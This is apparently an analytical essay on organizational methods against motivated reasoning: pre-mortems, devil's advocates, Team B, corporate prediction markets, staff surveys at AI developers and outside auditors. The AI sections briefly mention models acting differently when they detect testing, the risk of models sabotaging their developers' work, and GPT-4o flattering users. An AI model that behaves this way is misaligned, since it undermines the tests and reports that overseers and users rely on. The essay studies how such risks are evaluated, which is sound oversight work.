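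Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run pre-mortems on national security plans inside the US government, warn that the results, or just the fact that a pre-mortem took place, may leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for a strategy. They also warn that participants may use the exercise to weaken a plan. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. A company worried about lawsuits could be tempted to do the same, but then its board and auditors would never learn what the staff had feared.

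### What the 30% figure measured

Articles recommending pre-mortems often claim that the method improves foresight by 30%. The figure comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, they found that imagining an event has already happened increases the "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%.

Collins explains in *The premortem* that people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers did not assess the quality or correctness of the reasons. If one group lists ten reasons a launch might fail and another lists 13, the extra three could include the real danger or be trivial. To measure foresight, researchers would have to wait for the outcome and check which group had named its actual causes.

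Later experiments mostly measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, asked 178 university students to assess a plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak using one of five methods. According to Collins, a pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons.

The students then suggested solutions, and confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. That may be reasonable if the solutions are good. But an AI team could similarly list six ways its safety case might be wrong, write a paragraph answering each, and end up reassured by fixes that nobody has tested.

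A small replication supports the effect on confidence. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a university's plan to make everyone change their passwords after a security breach. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task, a large effect (0.81 standard deviations). A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing a pre-mortem alone and doing it in a group, though a sample that small could easily miss one. Veinott also worked on the original study, which the method's inventor coauthored, so more independent tests would be useful.

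The most worrying evidence comes from a conference poster, *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), which reports four studies with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Pre-mortems reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did one were more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and were no more likely to act to improve their results.

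These people were judging their own prospects, mostly alone, which is different from a team reviewing a shared plan. Still, an AI team could easily blame an imagined catastrophe on a brilliant attacker or a careless customer and leave out its own testing. A leader could ask that at least half of the reasons concern the company's own decisions. In the lawsuit experiments described earlier, negotiators became less biased when they were told to list weaknesses in their own case, an instruction that left them little room to blame anyone else.

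Only one of these experiments assessed the quality of what people produced. Collins describes a 2016 study by Gallop and colleagues, in which 101 experienced program managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Each team spent 45 minutes either brainstorming or doing a pre-mortem, and a panel of senior faculty members then scored the results without knowing which method the team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible, and they were better at spotting the unexpected problems that had arisen in the real project behind the exercise. This is closer to a test of foresight than anything in the 1989 study, but it involved only about 20 teams and one case.

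Field evidence is encouraging but lacks a comparison group. EFCOG, an association of US Department of Energy contractors, reviewed 39 pre-mortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. Staff there credited the method with greatly improving their ability to identify risks, and EFCOG had chosen to study it because of that reputation.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

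In a pre-mortem, everyone criticizes the plan for an hour, while a devil's advocate criticizes it throughout the discussion. In a related method, dialectical inquiry, one side builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the two sides debate.

Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in a 1990 meta-analysis. His main finding, as summarized by De Dreu and Weingart (2003), was that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. The advantage of dialectical inquiry was less clear.

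Sincere disagreement seems to work better still. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared groups that contained a real dissenter with groups in which someone had been told to play devil's advocate. The groups with an advocate either knew that she held the view she was arguing for, knew that she disagreed with it, or did not know what she thought. Groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups in any of these three conditions.

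Surprisingly, the role did worse even when the advocate believed what she was saying. One explanation is that colleagues discount an argument that someone was assigned to make. They also can't change the mind of a person playing a part, so they have less reason to engage with her. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. If this holds in companies, appointing a team's real skeptic as its devil's advocate may make the skeptic easier to dismiss.

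The finding also holds outside student samples. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favor. Having a member who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than assigning a devil's advocate did.

Dissent can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), 135 three-person groups chose among four job candidates. Each member had only some of the information, and a group could identify the best candidate only by combining what all three knew. Groups whose members all initially favored the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups whose members disagreed did significantly better, even when all of them were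 initially wrong, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively. They did better still when one member initially favored the best candidate.

Other experiments found more benefit from devil's advocates. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, which used the same kind of problem, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, though with more personal friction. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) found that groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less prone to keep putting money into a losing option.

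These results are compatible. An appointed critic is usually better than none, and a sincere critic is better than an appointed one. However, De Dreu and Weingart report that the benefits disappear quickly as conflict becomes more intense.

The experiments also leave out most of what makes dissent hard at a company. Participants had no financial stake in the outcome, and dissenters did not have their performance reviewed later by the people they had disagreed with. An appointed devil's advocate has some protection because colleagues know that criticism is her job, so the role may be more useful in a company than it was in the laboratory.

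A manager who wants sincere dissent has to find people who already disagree. The manager could identify them by collecting estimates privately before a meeting. The manager could also bring in outside critics, but the result would depend heavily on who selects them.

### Israel's review office and Team B

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israeli military intelligence had seen the troops gathering but interpreted the movements as an exercise, because its analysts believed Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel.

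After an official inquiry, the intelligence directorate set up a small review office to argue against its own assessments. The office's Aramaic nickname, *Ipcha Mistabra*, means roughly "the opposite is more likely". According to a 2007 paper by Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, the office had experienced officers whom the analysts respected. They wrote papers disputing the directorate's conclusions and sent them to its chief and to the country's main decision-makers. They also examined dangerous developments that nobody thought likely.

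The office is a standing devil's advocate, and the experiments suggest that its readers might discount what it writes. Its rank and direct access to decision-makers partly make up for that. Kuperwasser admired the office, but he had helped run the organization it belonged to. Nobody has measured how often the office changed an assessment. It still existed in October 2023, when Israeli intelligence believed that Hamas did not want a war. Accounts differ on how strongly the office had challenged that belief, but Hamas's attack still surprised Israel.

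The United States tried using sincere dissenters in 1976. Some of the government's outside advisers thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. They had reason to, because the agency had underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would build in the 1960s. George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, let panels of outsiders write a rival estimate from the same secret information. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the best-known panel, which covered Soviet objectives and came to be called Team B.

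Team B's own report stated that the organizers had deliberately chosen people known to take a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The panel reached darker conclusions, in one case by counting a lack of evidence in favor of the threat. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a working way to detect submarines other than by sound, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed such a system because they had put so much effort into the problem.

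Anne Hessing Cahn, who studied the Team B report after its release, found that it had predicted the Soviets would have about 500 of one type of bomber by early 1984, when they actually had 235. The CIA later concluded that its own estimates from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s had exaggerated how fast Soviet nuclear forces would modernize, so on that question Team B was pushing up an estimate that was already too high.

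Pipes and his defenders argued that the CIA had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. This challenge was legitimate, and the agency's analysts probably needed to hear it. But everyone on the panel leaned the same way, so nobody on it had a reason to notice when it was overcorrecting. News of the exercise also leaked within weeks, and Team B's conclusions were used as arguments in a political campaign, the kind of danger that worried Miller and Rosenblum.

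An AI developer could repeat this mistake by picking only alarmed critics or only friendly ones. Critics already convinced that the next model would be catastrophic would explain away reassuring results, much as an eager product team explains away alarming ones. Friendly critics would find few problems. A panel whose members disagree with one another is harder to manage, but the hiring experiment suggests that it would do better even if none of them were right at the start.

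### Attacking the model and attacking the safety judgment

When AI developers mention red-teaming, they usually mean attacking a model. Testers try to get it to give dangerous help, break its rules or misuse the tools it controls. Each successful attack reveals a fault that engineers can try to fix.

Red-teaming the judgment that the model is safe is different from red-teaming the model. The red team examines the written argument for release and looks for problems such as a missing test, an unsupported assumption or an alternative explanation for a good result.

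Suppose a model's red team makes 300 attempts to get dangerous help from it, and all of them fail. A second red team, assigned to examine the risk judgment, would ask what that result rules out. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 300 failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, and about 1,000 of 100,000 similar attempts after launch would succeed. The second team would also ask whether real attackers might be more skilled or patient than the testers, and whether the model behaved differently because it could tell it was being tested.

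The first kind of red-teaming is routine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all describe it in the reports they publish with major models, and they often hire outside groups to do some of it. The second kind appears much less often in public documents, and pre-mortems and devil's advocates hardly appear at all.

Among AI developers, Anthropic has described its use of appointed dissenters in the most detail. In 2025 one team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported the results, and a separate Alignment Stress-Testing team critiqued the report before executives decided which safeguards a model needed. In October 2025 the company also published a long argument that its models posed a very low risk of sabotaging its work or its customers, with a critical review by the stress-testing team. The reviewers accepted the overall conclusion. The models were already in use by then, so the review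 could not have delayed their release.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a related job. Its members are senior staff who examine the evidence on a model's risks and safeguards, and can ask for more. They weigh the whole case and make a recommendation, so they are more like judges than a red team, which has no duty to be balanced. The reviewers at both companies are employees and may hold company shares.

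Findings have changed some releases and not others.

| Release | What testers found | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off | Released it, then withdrew it within days |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests could not rule out that it would help people make biological or chemical weapons | Released it with stronger safeguards than earlier models had |
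| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | It was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software | Limited access to selected organizations |

The GPT-4o case is the most useful of these for judging the method, because OpenAI later explained how it had made the decision. The update made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's formal tests did not check for flattery, and their results were good, as were those of a trial with a small share of users. The company's only reason for doubt was its testers' unease. It launched the update. A week later, it called that the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block future launches, even when the numbers looked good.

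The testers warned that something was wrong but could not say exactly what, and the company gave their vague warning less weight than a precise score on tests that did not cover the problem. A red team assigned to review the company's judgment could have asked whether any test would have detected what the testers were sensing, since none would have detected flattery.

In the two Anthropic cases, the findings were about what a model could do, and the company already had a policy linking dangerous capabilities to stronger safeguards. It is harder to find a published case in which critics attacked the reasoning behind a risk estimate and the estimate changed. Such cases may exist but go unpublished, because a company that corrects an argument before publication has little reason to print the earlier version. A developer could make them visible by publishing its risk estimate from before the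 critics' review alongside the final one and explaining any change.

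## Prediction markets and anonymous forecasts inside firms

An employee who doubts a plan in a pre-mortem or a review has to persuade her colleagues. In a prediction market, where prices serve as probabilities, she can bet against them instead, and she profits if she is right. Executives can't talk her out of her bet, though they can still ignore the price.

### From a price to a probability

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a product ships by June, and nothing otherwise, trades at 70 cents. An engineer who thinks the chance is 40% can sell contracts for 70 cents each and expect to pay out 40 cents on each. Her sales push the price down, and people who disagree with her push it back up by buying. The price stops moving when nobody sees enough profit to keep trading, and managers can treat that price as the group's probability.

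This requires buyers and sellers, and only a dozen people at a company may know anything about a particular question. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, solved this problem of thin markets with an automated market maker, a program that will always trade and that adjusts its price after each trade. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, describe an equivalent version in which the program keeps track of a cost function. For Hanson's logarithmic scoring rule, the function is

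C = b ln(sum of exp(q/b))

Here q is the number of shares that traders hold in each outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The company chooses b, and a larger b means it takes more money to move the price. A trader pays the amount by which her purchase raises C. The price of an outcome is its exp(q/b) divided by the sum.

For a yes/no question with b = 100, C starts at 100 ln 2, or about 69.3, and both prices start at 50%. If a trader buys 50 "yes" shares, C rises to 100 ln(exp(0.5) + 1), or about 97.4. She pays the difference, about 28.1, and the price of "yes" rises to about 62%. If the event happens, she collects 50, for a gain of about 21.9; otherwise she loses the 28.1.

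In a prediction market that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader's expected profit is highest if she stops buying when the price equals her own probability, so she has a reason to reveal what she believes. The company's loss on a yes/no question can never exceed b ln 2, where b is the rule's liquidity parameter. If b is 100 and each share pays $1, the maximum loss is about $69.

### Google, Ford, Koch and Hewlett-Packard

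Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries ("Firm X" in the version published in 2015), which makes fuels, chemicals and other basic materials. They compared early market prices with the companies' own forecasts.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
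| Main questions | Company goals, such as user numbers and deadlines | Weekly car sales, and interest in new features | Commodity prices, the economy and politics |
| Reward for good trading | A raffle worth about $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter | A raffle for a few $100 gift certificates | Recognition |
| Market's mean squared error, against the in-house forecast | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8% to 9% lower |
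| Bias toward good news | Large | Large for features, small for sales | Almost none |

Mean squared error is the average of the squared forecast errors, so a 26% reduction means the typical error was about 14% smaller. Ford's market faced the toughest comparison, against an expert whose sales forecasts the company used to plan production. But Ford's sample was small, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. At Google and Koch, the markets were compared with estimates that in-house experts had made when setting up the contracts, perhaps with less effort.

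Google's traders were most overoptimistic about employees' own work. They overpriced contracts on the best outcomes for the company by about 10 percentage points on average, and by about 24 points for contracts on whether a project would finish on time. By that estimate, an on-time contract priced at 50% paid off only about a quarter of the time. On outside news, such as a competitor's plans, they underpriced the best outcomes by about 11 points. Koch's traders mostly bet on events they could not influence, and they showed almost no bias in either direction.

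Some employees may have bet on their own projects to impress managers, which would be misreporting rather than motivated reasoning. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz also found that when Google's share price rose by 2%, the prices of contracts on good outcomes rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for about a day. Employees trying to impress managers would have no obvious reason to bet more heavily after the share price rose, so at least part of the optimism was probably sincere.

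Other employees corrected much of the optimistic bias. Members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades and leaned toward optimism, as did new hires. Long-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money. Traders with good records also bet against the bias, while those with poor records tended to drop out. By the end of the period, the bias at Google had essentially disappeared.

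This is the most encouraging result for anyone worried about motivated reasoning, because the market paid people with relevant knowledge and no stake in a project to correct those who had a stake. But Cowgill had helped create Google's markets as an employee, and he and Zitzewitz chose these three companies partly because their markets were among the largest, so smaller or short-lived markets may have done worse. The bias can also come back. Google launched a second market in 2020, and its creator found the same optimism there.

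Hewlett-Packard ran an earlier and much smaller experiment. Chen and Plott (2002), in *Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, describe 12 markets held between 1996 and 1999, most of them on a product's monthly sales. Each lasted a week, with 7 to 26 active traders, mainly from marketing and finance. They traded at lunchtime and in the evening because managers did not want the markets to distract them from work. A few researchers who knew little about the products also traded, to keep the markets active.

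Hewlett-Packard had official forecasts for eight of the 12 questions, and the market's forecast was closer in six of them. The improvement was modest, with an average error across the eight of 22% for the official forecasts and 20% for the market. For one product, the official forecast was 1,838 units, the market's was about 1,794, and actual sales were 1,152. The traders and the official forecasters probably shared a wrong idea about demand. The official forecasters also seem to have consulted the market more than once, so the two sets of forecasts were not fully independent.

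Traders could also try to distort a price on purpose. In a laboratory experiment published in 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter gave some traders an incentive to distort prices, and prices stayed as accurate as before. When a manipulator pushes a price too high, other traders can profit by selling. However, Cowgill and Zitzewitz note that a later experiment found that the effect of manipulation depended on how traders' information overlapped. They also note that companies often restrict who can trade. If most of the people allowed to trade on a launch are on the launch team, few others may be able to trade against them.

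### Why companies dropped their markets

Google's first prediction market closed in 2011, although its forecasts had been good. Schwarz explains in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024) that the team had treated it as a trial for a public product. American gambling law was an obstacle to launching one, regulators lost interest after the financial crisis, and the founders moved on.

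Schwarz built the second market. About 15,000 employees had used it by late 2022, but he had trouble getting managers to use it. Before that, he had tried to start a market on safety measures at Waymo, the self-driving car company. A vice president there agreed that it would spread information across divisions, but said his division's goal was to restrict such information. At Google, managers who forecast the need for data centers mostly accepted that a market would be more accurate. But their bosses judged them on whether a forecast was transparent and easy to adjust, so greater accuracy would not have helped them much.

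Other executives disliked what the markets predicted. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or limited a market after it forecast problems with projects. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. They suggest that the executives may have preferred a vaguer measure of their own performance, or may already have known about the problems and wanted to keep them from staff. A third possible reason is legal, since a price that reveals a coming failure can be inside information. Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price.

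Managers sometimes acted on a market's forecast. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and employees bet heavily that it would fail again. A senior manager joked to the whole company about the "lack of brown-nosing", then changed the plan and made the hire that quarter. The manager could have closed the market instead, so a developer that wanted market prices to count in a release decision would need a rule that only the board can suspend a market.

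### Starting from the record of similar projects

In reference class forecasting, which requires no trading, a planner sets aside the details of her own project, finds out how far similar projects missed their estimates, and corrects her estimate by that amount. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s, arguing that people plan by imagining the steps ahead and neglect the record of earlier plans.

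In 2002 the consultancy Mott MacDonald reviewed 50 large British public works projects for the Treasury and found that those procured in the traditional way had cost 47% more than planned, on average. The Treasury then told departments to add an explicit allowance for optimism. In 2004 Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and the consultancy COWI calculated allowances for the Department for Transport. Among 46 past rail projects, half had overrun by more than 40% and a fifth by more than 57%. Planners with a £100 million estimate for a railway would therefore budget £140 million if they could accept an even chance of overspending, or £157 million to reduce that chance to one in five.

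That year, reviewers used these figures to raise the cost estimate for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh from £320 million to £400 million. The city later built a different, shortened route, which opened in 2014 and cost £776 million. The estimate and the final cost aren't directly comparable, but the case suggests that even a corrected estimate can be far too low.

The British figures are good evidence that planners were too optimistic, but it is harder to show that the correction improves projects. A bigger budget makes overruns look smaller even if the railway costs the same, and managers who know about the extra 40% may spend it. The method's main advantage against motivated reasoning is that the project team doesn't choose the size of the correction. But the team can still argue for a favorable reference class by claiming that its railway has more in common with roads, which overran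 by much less.

### Betting on a rare catastrophe

Suppose a market opens at the assessor's estimate from the earlier examples, 0.6%, when the model's true risk of causing a catastrophe within a year is 3%. With b = 100 and shares that pay $1 if the catastrophe happens, a colleague who knows the true risk could raise the price to 3% by buying about 163 shares for $2.44. Her expected profit looks like $2.46, because she has a 3% chance of collecting $163.

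But if the catastrophe would kill her or bankrupt the company, the shares are worthless to her whatever the risk, and she loses $2.44. Anyone who bets against the catastrophe wins in every case where bets are settled. The price would therefore drift toward zero even if every trader believed the risk was 3%.

Traders would also have few outcomes to learn from. Traders at Google saw results every quarter, which is how the better ones came to dominate. If a developer released 100 models, each with an independent 3% risk of catastrophe, it would have about a 5% chance of seeing none. If the risk were 0.6%, that chance would be 55%. Even 100 releases might not show which figure was right, and no developer releases that many frontier models in a few years.

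Reference class forecasting fails for a similar reason. There are no earlier AI catastrophes to count, and forecasters who use analogies can choose between nuclear accidents, pandemics and new software. These lead to very different risk estimates, so a team that wants to launch can pick the one that justifies launching.

A shared bias distorts prices even when contracts pay out. A market averages out errors that differ from person to person, but if every trader underestimates a risk by a factor of five, the price will be too low by the same factor. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that Google employees who sat within a few feet of one another traded in very similar ways. Google had thousands of engineers with no stake in any given deadline, whereas most employees at an AI developer may own shares whose value depends on the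 next big model. That would leave fewer people to bet against the shared view.

Finally, a price can change the decision it is meant to inform. If the colleague's purchase persuades the board to hold the model back, the catastrophe can't happen and she loses her money. The company could refund all bets whenever it stops a release. She would then break even, but earn nothing for a trade that may have prevented a catastrophe.

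### Questions that pay out soon

One fix is to bet on near-term warning signs. A developer could open markets on whether outside testers will break a model's safeguards within three months, or whether they will find a dangerous ability that the developer's own tests missed. These questions pay out while the participants still work at the company, and the company can ask dozens of them a year. The results also give it a reference class, since they show how often its staff have been wrong about safeguards.

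Ford asked employees to predict whether focus groups would like proposed features, such as an in-car vacuum cleaner. It avoided the refund problem by showing every feature to a focus group, regardless of the feature's market price. An AI developer could commit to having outsiders test every model, including those it decides not to release. Traders would then profit from a correct warning even if it stopped the launch.

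Ford's feature markets were also the least accurate that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied. Employees overestimated interest by about 11 percentage points on average, and features that staff supported only mildly seem never to have won over a focus group. The data covered only about two weeks, so traders might have improved with more time. Ford then switched to paying out based on the market's own final price. That removes the need to wait for an outcome, but it rewards traders for guessing what their colleagues will think. If an AI developer settled bets on catastrophes this way, the bets would measure staff opinion about the risk.

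Someone also has to infer the risk of catastrophe from the market price on a warning sign, and motivated reasoning can bias that inference. The price can still expose a weak step in the argument. If the 0.6% estimate assumes a 6% chance that outsiders will break the safeguards within three months, but employees' bets imply a 30% chance, the board has a specific reason to question the estimate.

A small safety team may be able to pool individual forecasts instead of running a market. In *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups*, Chen, Fine and Huberman (2001) measured each person's willingness to take risks, then pooled the individual forecasts, taking those differences into account. In their experiments, the pooled forecast was far better than a thin market's and better than the best individual's. A developer could collect a dozen anonymous written probabilities and add a few from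 people who own none of its shares.

### Markets and surveys at AI developers

Google and Anthropic have both tried internal markets. In 2022, Schwarz and Google's language-model researchers started a forecasting contest with prizes. Employees predicted how large Google's next model would be and when its products would use such models. Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT and surprised Google's executives. Schwarz regrets that the questions were about Google, when executives needed forecasts about its competitors. In 2024, an Anthropic employee announced that the company had an internal market with a "focus on decision-makers". It isn't clear whether the market has informed any release decision.

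Anthropic has described its use of a staff survey in much more detail. Under its safety framework, it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic". If so, the company would have to make a case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the model did so well on most automated tests that the tests could no longer rule out this ability. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical employees.

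The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the tools around it. Of the 16 people surveyed, 11 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then went back to the other five. It concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety framework decided that the model had not crossed the threshold.

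Anthropic was open about how close the decision was. It called the case weaker than for any previous model, published the original split, and prepared a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. It also surveyed employees in a range of roles, whereas earlier surveys had focused on heavy users of the model. But it had not decided in advance how many "yes" answers would count as crossing the threshold.

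METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes further problems with the survey. One of the five employees in the follow-up never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 people had put the chance below 50%. The survey's opening line told employees that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. One table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months, which may have nudged people toward low answers. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as anything under 50%.

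That last choice leaves out a lot of information. If the 11 people who answered "unlikely" meant 10%, the three who answered "likely" meant 60%, and the other two meant 90%, the average would be about 29%. A board should treat that very differently from "none of 16".

Questioning only the alarming answers is uneven scrutiny, which makes motivated reasoning hard to notice. The questioning could lower the number of people who thought the model had crossed the threshold but could not raise it, because nobody asked the other 11 whether they had misunderstood. Anthropic contacted the five by direct message, so the employees also knew it could see who had answered what. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, although it read only summaries of them.

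METR agreed that the risk from this model automating research was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model doing so. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either a "below 1%" option or a free choice of percentage. Anthropic could also follow up with everyone or no one, and have someone outside the company collect the answers. Because the question had a three-month deadline, the company could have tried to build the better tools and then scored each employee's forecast, to learn whose judgment to trust when the next model came up for release.

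## Outside auditors: who chooses and pays them

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has made factories with a high potential to pollute submit a yearly environmental audit by an outside firm. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor, as companies usually do for financial audits, so an auditor who reports illegal pollution may lose a client. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement.

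### The Gujarat experiment

Auditors in Gujarat must visit a plant three times a year, take air and water samples and have a laboratory analyze them. Doing this at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and some audits reportedly cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

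The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the existing system and changed four things for the other 233:

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
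- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat some readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particles in chimney smoke, the auditors had reported 93% of readings as within the legal limit, most of them just below it. In the repeat measurements, 59% were over the limit.

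Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of this difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limit the influence of the highest readings.

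The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power unless pollution was far above the limit, so other plants had little to fear from an accurate report. A separate report on the project by Duflo and colleagues gives preliminary results from a second experiment, which raised government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. In both experiments, better information had little effect where a penalty was unlikely.

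Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes to the audit system only as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They argue that some would have been weak alone. Without repeat measurements, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report, and auditors with a reputation for leniency would still attract business if plants chose their own auditors.

Two of the parts may have mattered separately. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began. Audit firms whose readings had recently been checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system. But the researchers did not randomize either comparison, so something else could have changed at the same time.

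Much of the false reporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate, because an auditor who skips a measurement and writes down a number just below the limit knows he made it up. An outside assessor of an AI model may instead run every test and then interpret ambiguous results too generously without noticing.

### Auditors who believe their own reports

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that most biased auditing is of this second kind. They describe how an accountant could drift into approving false accounts. In the first year, she accepts a practice at the edge of the rules. The next year, the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that she should have objected before. By the third year, she is approving accounts that clearly break the rules and hoping the client will fix the problem before the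 next audit.

Penalties do little to stop this drift because an auditor who objects upsets the client immediately, while a lawsuit over a bad audit may come years later or never. An auditor whose judgment has drifted also doesn't think she is doing anything a court would punish.

When the SEC held hearings on auditor independence in 2000, its commissioners looked for an email or memo proving that consulting fees had corrupted an audit. Industry lobbyists said there was no evidence of even one tainted audit. An auditor who sincerely believes her conclusion would never write such a memo, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the fees had no effect.

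Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the idea by asking 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms to judge five ambiguous accounting cases each. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. No real client or fee was involved. The auditors had come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after the Enron scandal, and the consent form mentioned bias, so they were probably on their guard against it.

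Some of the auditors worked out their own figures before judging the company's, and others did so afterward. The order made no significant difference. This counts slightly against the 2006 article's recommendation that auditors make independent assessments instead of just approving or rejecting a client's, but the test was weak because each auditor did both tasks in one questionnaire.

In a second experiment, members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. They then privately estimated its value and earned a bonus for coming close to the value impartial experts had chosen, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. How the researchers paid the advisers made no significant difference, and even those on a flat fee were biased. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about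 $0.1 million, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the experts' value.

A fixed fee may therefore not be enough if the assessor still feels she works for the company. The Gujarat scheme changed that relationship as well as the fee, because the plant neither chose nor paid the auditor.

### When rating agencies changed customers

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the issuer (the borrower) is to repay. They used to charge the investors who read the ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974 (Jiang, Stanford and Xie 2011). Between those years, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

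Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While investors were paying S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose to the same level. They rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where S&P had a greater conflict of interest. A general change in S&P's methods would not obviously produce that pattern.

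Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh before. But a later study, *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2014), weakens that explanation. It found that Moody's ratings became more favorable to issuers than S&P's after Moody's went public. The difference was larger for clients with whom Moody's had a greater conflict of interest, and there was little evidence that the higher ratings predicted default better.

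Defenders of the rating agencies argue that no single fee is worth losing investors' trust. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings, describes this argument but cites several papers finding that who pays affects ratings. Reputation would probably restrain an assessor of catastrophic AI risk even less, because investors eventually learn which bonds defaulted, while people seldom discover that an estimate of a rare catastrophe was bad.

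### Taking the choice away from the company

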